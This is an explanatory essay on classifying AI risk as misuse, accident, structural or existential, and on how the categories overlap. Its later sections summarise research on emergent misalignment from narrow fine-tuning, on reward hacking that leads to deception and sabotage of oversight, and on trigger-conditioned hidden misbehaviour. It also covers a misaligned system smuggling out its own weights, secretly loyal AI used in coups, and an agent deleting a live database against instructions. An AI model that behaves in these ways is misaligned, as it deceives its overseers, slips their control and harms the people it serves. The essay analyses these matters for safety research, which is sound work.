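# Misuse, Accident, Structural and Existential Risk from AI: Whether the Categories Overlap and Whether One Safety Practice Can Reduce Them All

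## What misuse, accident, structural and existential risk mean

People who study the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might do often use the categories of misuse, accident, structural risk and existential risk. The first three describe how a harm comes about, while existential risk describes how bad the outcome is. That last term comes from a wider literature that also deals with asteroids and nuclear war.

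Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a scammer might clone a person's voice and phone that person's family to ask for money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes documented cases of this. The voice software works as designed, and the scammer intends the harm.

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in a way its makers and users did not intend. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a case from July 2025, when an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Accident risk includes simple mistakes and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways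 that its developers did not intend and would not endorse.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives and competition, so changing one actor's behaviour would leave most of it in place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give a nuclear example in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the exposed state would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its leaders were cautious. This could lead to a war in which neither side used AI weapons.

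Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The standard AI example is an irreversible loss of control over AI systems that ends in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether this is plausible.

### From two kinds of risk to three

In early 2019, AI policy dealt mostly with misuse and accidents, a division that the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing for the law and security site Lawfare, called a prevailing approach in the field. People worried about misuse looked to biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can help or harm people. They discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from those who might misuse them. People worried about accidents turned to machine-learning engineers, and wanted systems that could be inspected and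 would not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident views both tend to stop at "the last step in a causal chain", which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, with earlier points where policy could intervene.

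Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not call up their armies gradually or in part. Governments that saw themselves as acting defensively, and were unsure what their neighbours would do, therefore had little room to wait. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains worked as intended. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates how a technology could raise the risk of war but does not prove that this one did.

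The misuse, accident and structural views differ on whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. In the misuse view, it is a malicious individual, whose motives or access one might change. In the accident view, it is an engineer, who might have been more careful or more competent. In both cases, a change in one agent could reduce the danger considerably. The structural view starts from situations where such a change would not help much, because someone else under the same pressure would do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

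AI can change the situation that people compete in, as in the nuclear example or by favouring large firms until markets become monopolies, and existing competition can also change how people build and run AI. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators at first blamed brittle computer vision, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that system off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

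The same pressure is harder to relieve between states because no higher authority sets rules for them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who was well aware that autonomous weapons carry a serious accident risk. He still thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

In their 2019 essay, Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a "perspective" to use alongside misuse and accident, and applied it to a crash that anyone would also call an accident. Later authors turned structural risk into a category. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) credits the essay with dividing AI risks into accidental, structural and misuse risks, and most schemes since then have kept some version of that division.

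### Existential and catastrophic

Discussions of existential risk usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work from 2002 and 2013. As Vold and Harris explain, Bostrom classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of people at risk, including people not yet born, and severity is how badly the outcome would affect them. An existential risk is extreme in both, because it affects all or almost all future generations and brings death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago is the clearest case. A global catastrophic risk is just as severe but affects fewer people, or affects just as many people but less severely. Bostrom's examples include a large pandemic and the thinning of the ozone layer.

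A second way to draw the line is by whether humanity could recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025), drawing on Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 work, call a risk existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. That includes both extinction and a world in which everyone survives under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Catastrophic harm is very large harm from which recovery is possible. Grey and Segerie put its threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population and cite as examples the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The influenza killed well under a tenth of the people then alive, so the threshold only makes sense as a count of people affected, not of deaths. Other authors draw the line elsewhere or not at all, so two estimates of "catastrophic" risk may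 not cover the same harms.

Scholars also disagree about which outcomes make a risk existential. Nearly all include extinction, but few think only extinction counts. Some add the collapse of civilisation, and some add futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Whether nuclear war qualifies can depend on the definition. It is plainly a global catastrophic risk, but the experts whom Vold and Harris cite give it a fairly low probability of ending the species. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone directly, and extinction, if it came, would more probably come over years, through uninhabitable land and a lack of essential resources. Vold and Harris expect that AI, too, would be more likely to cause extinction indirectly than directly, and they consider direct extinction even less likely than indirect. Human extinction has never happened, so none of these judgements rests on observed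 frequencies, which is why Vold and Harris decline to assign probabilities.

"Existential" describes an outcome, which can have different causes. Vold and Harris organise their chapter around three: people lose control of a system that behaves in unintended ways (an accident), an arms race destabilises relations between states (a structural risk), or someone turns AI into a weapon (misuse).

### How later schemes divide the field

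Classifications published since 2019 divide these risks differently, mostly because they serve different purposes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) aims to identify sources of risk that call for intervention, and labels its four causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by the remedy each one needs (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work). It therefore considers who has bad intent, since stopping a hostile user takes different tools from stopping a hostile system.

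| Scheme | Divisions | Question it answers | Place of existential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Misuse, accident, structure | Whose behaviour would have to change? | No heading of its own |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | What is the source of the danger? | The far end of any of the four |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Who, if anyone, intended the harm? | No heading; the concern throughout is severe harm to humanity |
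| Grey and Segerie, 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Who or what is responsible? And, separately, how bad is it? | The top of a separate scale of severity |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | What failed or went wrong? | Chiefly under malfunctions, as loss of control |
| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, catastrophic and existential | What does the harm fall on, and how bad is it? | A heading shared with catastrophic harm |

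Classifications differ most in where they place accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues divide them into organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks include AI disasters caused by a combination of human factors and complex systems, like Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as well as the theft or leak of a model from a careless developer. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control because the systems have become more intelligent than humans.

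Shah and colleagues divide accidents differently, by whether the AI system knew it was doing something its developer did not intend. They call it a mistake if an agent running a power grid causes a blackout by overloading a line that it didn't know needed maintenance. They call it misalignment if a system gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. They use "knowing" loosely, to include even a bias that the system picked up in training and follows as if by instinct. Bengio and colleagues class both mistakes and misalignment as malfunctions.

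The meaning of misuse looks more stable, though its scope depends on the wording. Shah and colleagues require the user to be acting against the developer's intent. Read literally, that excludes a government that builds its own AI system to persecute people, a case the broader definition includes.

"Structural" and "systemic" risk have different meanings. Shah and colleagues keep close to the 2019 test and call a harm structural if no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it. Bengio and colleagues call a risk systemic if it results from the widespread use of capable AI across society, such as falling demand for some kinds of work, whether or not competition drives it. They also warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, applying it to general-purpose models because of the large-scale harm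 they could do.

The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, but one of its five categories, misuse, is a cause. It also defines catastrophic and existential risks together, as widespread harms that are "difficult to reverse". This definition covers both a disaster that takes fifty years to repair and one that can never be repaired, so it does not make the distinction that Bostrom and Ord drew between them.

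Anyone deciding where to spend effort on safety needs to know whether these categories overlap, so that a single chain of events can belong to several at once. They also need to know whether one safety practice can reduce misuse, accidents, structural risk and existential risk together. A safety practice here means a standing way of working, such as testing before release, monitoring, information security or outside audit.

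## Whether the categories exclude one another

A set of categories is a partition if every case falls into exactly one of them. The ABO blood groups form a partition because everyone has exactly one group. Hospital departments do not partition patients, because a diabetic with a broken leg needs two. If misuse, accident, structural and existential risk formed a partition, a government could assign each to a separate team, or add up their shares of the total danger, without counting anything twice.

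The categories do not form a partition, since many cases belong to several of them and some belong to none. That alone is no reason to drop them, because it is easy to build a partition that nobody could use. In *TASRA*, a classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every harm would fall into exactly one group, but nobody would learn anything. Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is only worth having if people can use it to find new risks or choose helpful interventions.

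### Severity and cause

Existential risk overlaps with the other three by definition, because it describes how severe a harm is, while they describe its cause. When an AI agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the accident harmed one company. If people lost control of far more capable systems and died out as a result, that would be both an accident and an existential catastrophe.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, met a similar problem when they combined 74 existing classifications of AI risk into one database. Some of the classifications sorted risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. Specific harms often did not fit under the causal headings, which were too broad to be much use alone. They gave up on a single scheme and built two, neither of which records severity. One labels a risk by its causes, and the other labels it by the kind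 of harm, such as loss of privacy.

A single route to an existential outcome can also combine several causes. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, a business owner whose company will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans its strategy and struggle otherwise. Bob suspects that if this trend continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys the system anyway, much as firms use petrol vehicles while expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems' only goal turns out to be that certain businesses nominally succeed, and they end up spending the resources of the universe on a host of thriving twenty-first-century companies. Grace counts the systems as misaligned and Bob as a misuser, because he knowingly chose this outcome. The people who made the technology or wrote the laws may have left such a decision to him by accident.

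Bob is a misuser only in a loose sense, since he wants a good business and merely accepts the harm. Even without misuse, the case involves misalignment, structural risk and existential risk. The risk is structural because Bob's refusal to buy the software would have changed little if his competitors had bought it.

### Structure as a perspective and as a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author defend the original reading of structure as a perspective on risk. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do things that end in harm. One can ask this about any risk, including a terrorist attack or a software fault, so structural risks don't form a separate category that could exclude the others.

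On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural, because every existential risk has a structural aspect. Whittlestone and her co-author suggest asking instead how much structural causes matter for a particular existential risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce that risk compared with other interventions.

Some people do talk about the share, though. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI ("x-risk") is structural, and in the next line he recommends *Clarifications* as a good primer. His claim only makes sense if structural risk is a category. Whittlestone and her co-author allow for that in a footnote to *Clarifications*, which says that anyone may define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially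 important, provided they make this clear and accept that the edges will be vague. Krueger's claim then has a meaning, but two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the share because they set different bars for "especially important".

Treated as a category, structural risk overlaps with misuse and accident in only some cases. Researchers may release language models because their reputations depend on publishing, and propagandists may then use the models to produce misinformation in bulk, which makes the risk both structural and a case of misuse. By contrast, Whittlestone and her co-author find that neither malice nor incompetence is needed for AI to create nuclear risk by helping states locate one another's weapons. Neither is needed for AI to create monopolies by favouring large firms, or to erode privacy by making surveillance systems more rewarding to build.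 These risks are purely structural unless somebody adds malice, such as a government that uses the surveillance to persecute its critics.

Whittlestone and her co-author also treat a fourth case as purely structural, but their argument here is weaker. In some stories about AI taking control of the future, competent people with no bad intent hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because that is the only way to stay competitive economically or militarily. They see no accident in this case because nobody is careless, which assumes that accidents require incompetence. If an accident is instead any case where an AI system behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend, then systems gradually taking control against people's wishes is both a structural problem and an accident, however competent everyone was.

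According to Critch and Russell, the "flash crash" of 2010 happened when trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, even though nobody intended the combined result. Whether the crash counts as an accident depends on whether "the system" means one firm's program or all of them.

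### The Uber crash

The usual example of a case that fits two categories is the 2018 Uber crash, in which engineers had switched off the self-driving car's emergency braking.

The Uber car's collision was an accident in that nobody at the company wanted the car to hit anyone. But the car failed to brake because the engineers had set it up that way, not because it malfunctioned, so "accident" describes the collision better than it describes the software.

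The crash could be called structural because competitive and career pressures influenced the engineers' choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped, but they doubt that technical improvements would have been enough while the incentives stayed the same. They say countries usually change such incentives through regulation and legal liability.

Shah and colleagues' stricter test gives a different answer, because it doesn't count a harm as structural if a single change could have prevented it. Leaving the brake enabled would probably have prevented this crash, so it fails the test. The wider risk of such crashes may still pass, because other engineers under the same pressure could have made the same choice in another car. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about the level of risk, while the stricter test is about a harm. Much of the disagreement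 over whether a given incident is structural may come from switching between the two.

Whittlestone and her co-author listed the crash as structural and said it could also be well described as an accident, given some incompetence among the engineers. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised the change would probably make the cars less safe. In the commenter's view, they had therefore decided to put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that their jobs left them no choice. One of the authors largely agreed, and said it would have been better to write that the crash "can partly be described as an accident".

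### Dangers that people know about and neglect

Krueger thinks that dividing AI harms into misuse, which somebody intended, and accidents, which nobody did, leaves out most of what people should worry about. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to others, as he thinks happens by default with any unregulated technology that has large side effects. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which he thinks almost nobody wants to do. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and so will accept some risk of extinction in return for a large personal benefit.

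Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's classification, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that suggested no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, answered that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

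Krueger granted that Shah had a good point. He still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives for developers to be less careful. He later said he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

Byrnes also gave a reason to keep some version of the distinction. An AI system could kill everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on, or because they wanted it to. He worries about the first case, but finds that people new to the subject tend to assume he means the second, even after he has corrected them many times. The forum post *Proposal* makes a similar case for calling unaligned AI an "accident risk", in the same sense as an industrial accident. It imagines a conversation, with invented figures, in which the new term raises a listener's chance of looking further into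 the subject from about 10% to about 30%. One commenter noted that "accident" may imply that the default path is safe, when many safety researchers think the default is disaster. People in both discussions argued from everyday examples and personal experience, which settle less than a survey of how listeners understand the word would.

The harder disagreement is about what counts as intending a disaster. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger proposed that a disaster is misuse if the developers intended it and an accident if they did not. He argued that if someone tries to become dictator by building an AI system but fails to align it, the resulting disaster is an accident, because the builder's goals do not matter if the builder cannot direct the system. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or that it was a known or predictable result of what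 they did. Elsewhere in the thread, he insisted that a known side effect is not an accident.

If two countries each told an AI system to win a war, and between them the systems killed everyone, neither system would have disobeyed its generals, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. He therefore agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk from AI, but he regards such cases as edge cases and thinks the line between intended and unintended behaviour is "pretty solid". Krueger doubts this, and replied that in the war example it would be odd to say that the designers intended humanity to die.

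The law has terms for degrees of fault between intending a harm and having no way to foresee it. A commenter on *Clarifications* listed five grades of fault, and Krueger's post includes a slide on the same subject, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. The commenter cited no legal text, and legal systems draw these lines in different places, so the scale is only a rough guide. The table applies it to a company that puts an AI agent in charge of a power grid and causes a blackout.

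| Grade of fault | What the company wanted or knew | Misuse or accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the blackout | Misuse |
| Oblique intent | It wanted lower costs and knew that a blackout would follow | Neither fits well |
| Recklessness | It knew that a blackout might follow | Accident for Byrnes, but not for Krueger |
| Negligence | It did not know of the danger but should have | Accident for Byrnes, but not for Krueger |
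| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | Accident |

Anyone who uses these grades has to say whose fault they are grading. In Grace's story, Bob is close to reckless because he suspects what will happen, while a legislator who never thought about the problem is at most negligent. Five grades describe each person's fault better than two labels do, but they still don't give the event as a whole a single grade.

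Some harms fit none of the three causes. Suppose a firm without competitors knows that its AI-driven news feed makes some teenagers ill, but keeps running it because it makes money. The feed works as intended, so the harm is not an accident. The firm does not set out to make anyone ill, so the harm is not misuse unless accepting a harm counts as intending it. The harm is not structural either, because the firm has no rivals and could end the harm by changing its own behaviour.

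Critch and Russell have a place for such harms. They call it wilful indifference, meaning that an AI system's creators knowingly allow it to do widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something like profit or influence. They reach it through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions:

- Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for the technology?
- Do its creators expect a major impact on society?
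- Do they expect a substantial risk to society?
- Do they intend harm?
- Are they acting for a state?

A case leaves the series at the first "no", so it cannot end up in two places, and every case ends up somewhere.

This is a true partition. Its drawback is that, after the opening question, it sorts harms only by what the technology's creators expected or wanted. Taken literally, it would classify a wave of voice-cloning scams by the expectations of the company that made the software, although the scammers did the harm on purpose. If no unified group is accountable for the technology, all the harm falls under what Critch and Russell label diffusion of responsibility, even if some of the people involved were malicious.

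### The case for keeping separate boxes

One way to keep the familiar categories is to sort each case by its main cause. A harm is then misuse if it comes mostly from malice, an accident if it comes mostly from incompetence, and structural if it comes mostly from incentives. In the comments on *Clarifications*, one co-author considered this rule and found it more confusing than helpful, because "it's pretty unclear what 'mostly' means". In the Uber crash, one would have to weigh the engineers' decision against the pressure that led to it, and there is no unit for doing so. The rule works better when one cause clearly dominates, such as when a scammer clones a voice to get money from the victim's family.

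Shah and colleagues can defend their categories more easily because they sort risks by remedy and do not need to identify a main cause. Unlike misuse and misalignment, mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated, so ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. Each structural risk often needs its own remedy, such as a new norm or institution.

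Overlap causes few problems for this approach. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and decline to call them a categorisation. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they would respond with measures against both, much as a hospital treats both conditions in a diabetic with a broken leg. Shah and colleagues leave open whether some combinations will need measures of their own.

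A commenter on Krueger's post had made a similar argument using guns. People die when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, when someone attacks a school, and when countries go to war. Better safety protocols help prevent the first kind of death, laws and security the second, and better international relations the third. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns, though he allowed that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts.

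Grouping risks by remedy has its own limitation, because the groups depend on who will apply the remedies. Shah and colleagues, who write as an AI developer, split unintended behaviour by an AI system into misalignment and mistakes because a developer would treat the two differently. They keep structural risk as one large area and leave it outside the scope of their paper because a developer can do much less about it. A competition regulator might reasonably separate monopolies from arms races and treat every technical failure as one problem for the company to fix. Each grouping could suit the work it was made for, but the developer and the regulator could still be unable to combine their figures.

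### What coders do when they must choose

In the March 2026 version of their repository, Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 AI risks from the 74 documents. The coders had enough information to classify 1,480 of them by cause. Each risk gets exactly one label under each causal heading.

| Heading | Label | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk | AI system | 42% |
| | Human | 38% |
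| | Other | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% |
| | Other (the remainder) | 30% |

The "other" rows are the closest measure of overlap here, but a poor one. For who or what causes the risk, "other" covers harms that arise from people and AI systems interacting, but also any risk whose source the original authors left unclear. For intent, the 30% labeled "other" includes risks that an author described without saying whether they were intentional. The coders followed each author's wording and did not guess what the author meant. The percentages describe what people have written about, so the 35% for intentional risks does not mean that misuse accounts for 35% of the harm or danger from AI.

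Slattery and colleagues also use "intentional" differently from Krueger and Byrnes. They label a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, the firm with the harmful news feed causes intentional harm because it expects the illness, whether or not it wants it. Byrnes's test depends on what the designers wanted, so it could classify the same harm as unintentional. Anyone who treats the repository's share of intentional risks as its share of misuse will therefore include some of the known side effects that Krueger wanted to keep out of that category.

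The repository's second scheme sorts risks by kind of harm, and its domains openly overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or under malicious actors. The coders had to file it under one domain, so they chose whichever seemed most relevant.

Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk and discuss it with the team where relevant. They have not tested whether independent users would choose the same labels, and they call for such a test. They report 91% agreement between two screeners, but only on which articles to include in their review.

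Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapted the MIT labels and applied them to 2,285 incidents in *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news reports. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. The experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two coders would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.74 means that they agreed on 87%.

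That is a respectable score, but it probably makes the categories look clearer than they are. A language model drafted the labels before the experts reviewed them, and two people who start from the same draft are more likely to agree. Zhang and colleagues also report a single kappa for all the labels, including timing, kind of harm and level of risk under the EU's AI Act. The experts could have agreed easily on some of these and disagreed about intent, and the overall figure would not show it.

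Another part of their work suggests where the difficulty lies. They trained language models on four-fifths of the labelled incidents and tested them on the rest. The best model for each heading matched the final expert label in 82% of incidents for who or what caused the harm, 79% for intent, and 54% for level of risk. Human coders may struggle with different cases than models do, but if people had similar trouble judging how serious an incident is, sorting by severity would be no easier than sorting by cause.

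Some agreement also comes from rewriting the categories. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) had volunteers label incidents separately, then adjusted the scheme each week to reduce disagreement between the labels. This is a sensible way to make categories usable, but a high kappa is no evidence that the categories exclude one another, because two coders who follow the same clear instruction about which label to prefer will agree even on a case that belongs under both.

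The Uber crash would be such a case. A coder using the MIT causal labels would have to choose the engineers, the car or "other" as the source, and would probably mark the death as unintentional. None of the causal labels covers the competition that made switching off the brake attractive. Slattery and colleagues list competitive dynamics as a kind of harm in their other scheme, alongside environmental damage.

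## How one kind of risk turns into another

A coder who files an incident under one label loses the order in which its causes occurred. That order matters because a pathway, a complete chain of causes ending in harm, can begin as one kind of risk and end as another. Grey and Segerie mention misuse that leads to misalignment because someone has corrupted a system's training. Researchers have produced something close to this in the laboratory many times. There is less evidence for other conversions, and for some there is little more than an argument.

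### Bad training data and broad misbehaviour

Developers often adapt a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of that job. This can unexpectedly change how the model behaves outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

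Comparisons with two other models narrowed down the cause. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that users had requested for a good reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly malicious in the original tests, so neither fine-tuning nor flawed code alone explained the change. It seemed to come from examples in which the assistant quietly harmed someone who had asked for help.

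The measured size of the effect depends on the questions used. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers left the model aligned, but fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. Asked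 how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer it writes and has no example answers to copy. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training draws on something already in the model. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This suggests that narrow training can activate a persona the model learned in pretraining.

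A person can also cause the change without supplying any bad examples. In reward hacking, a model learns to earn a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on 103 coding problems whose automatic checks were wrong and easy to cheat, and gave it hints about how to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated simulations, including one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Its behavior did not worsen in this way in runs where it never learned to cheat.

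Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, so the model's behaviour elsewhere seems to depend on what cheating implies as well as on the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favourably but still became misaligned, more so than models not trained on the documents.

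The hints make reward hacking easier in this experiment than in the accident it simulates. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

The effect also does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on twelve openly available models, with two training runs for most comparisons. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it, with at least 90% of the coding task already learned. Stopping early helps a careful developer who has introduced bad data by mistake, but it does not protect against a saboteur, who has no reason to stop.

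Training on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code made all twelve models misaligned, and stopping the training early could not prevent this without losing much of their performance on the task. The result may be less serious than it sounds, because some of the test questions concern safety and harm, and a model that answers those with reckless advice may simply be doing what it was taught.

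Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, avoid this problem by leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls barely changed, so the harmful answers were responsible for most of the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could still differ a good deal across the eight behaviours measured, which include deception, discrimination and dangerous content. A single rate therefore gives little idea of which harm to expect. However, they trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

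Other results suggest that fine-tuning can cause misalignment even without malicious content. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. Those rates are similar to some that other researchers have found with insecure code. Perhaps harmless oddities can make a model malicious, or perhaps the usual test also detects a general disturbance caused by strange training data. The nearly unchanged twin models in Domingues and colleagues' study count against the idea that any fine-tuning causes misalignment, but those models were trained on ordinary helpful answers, not odd ones.

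Researchers also disagree about how easily a developer could undo the damage. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery, when a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. They studied one main model and one main dataset, so their finding doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result, but it gives a reason to distrust very quick repairs.

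A repair may also hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

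The same happened with code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% when the prompt also contained cues from coding. Some models kept this pattern even after training on another 10,000 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues also used the newer GPT-4.1 to repeat the control in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. It gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled its training, so that control is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

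The experiments are good evidence that narrow training can cause broad misalignment in some models, and that standard tests can miss it. They don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. In each study the researchers chose the data or the flawed task in order to look for the effect, and no study traces a real attack or injury to it. The data may come from a saboteur, a careless contractor or a customer with unusual preferences. The same data will produce the same model in each case, so it will be impossible to tell from the model's behaviour who supplied them.

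### Secret loyalties

That ambiguity becomes dangerous when someone inside an AI company plants the aim on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describe systems with secret loyalties. Such a system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for one person or a small group. Their argument has several steps:

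- A senior person at a leading AI company has enough control over training to build in the loyalty.
- The system behaves normally in tests, so the company's other staff and outside customers trust it.
- Governments and armed forces put it to work in important roles.
- When an opportunity comes, the system helps the person it serves to seize power.

If the company uses its AI systems to build their successors, the loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next without the insider planting it again. The end point is power concentration, in which a few people gain more control over others than existing checks can limit.

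From the insider's point of view, a secretly loyal AI system is entirely a case of misuse. To a general whose logistics system stops taking orders, it looks like misalignment, because the system is pursuing an aim that nobody in the army intended. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment in terms of what the developer intended. A secretly loyal system is therefore misaligned if "the developer" means the company as a whole. But if it means the executive who ordered the training, the system is doing what its developer wanted, and neither definition fits.

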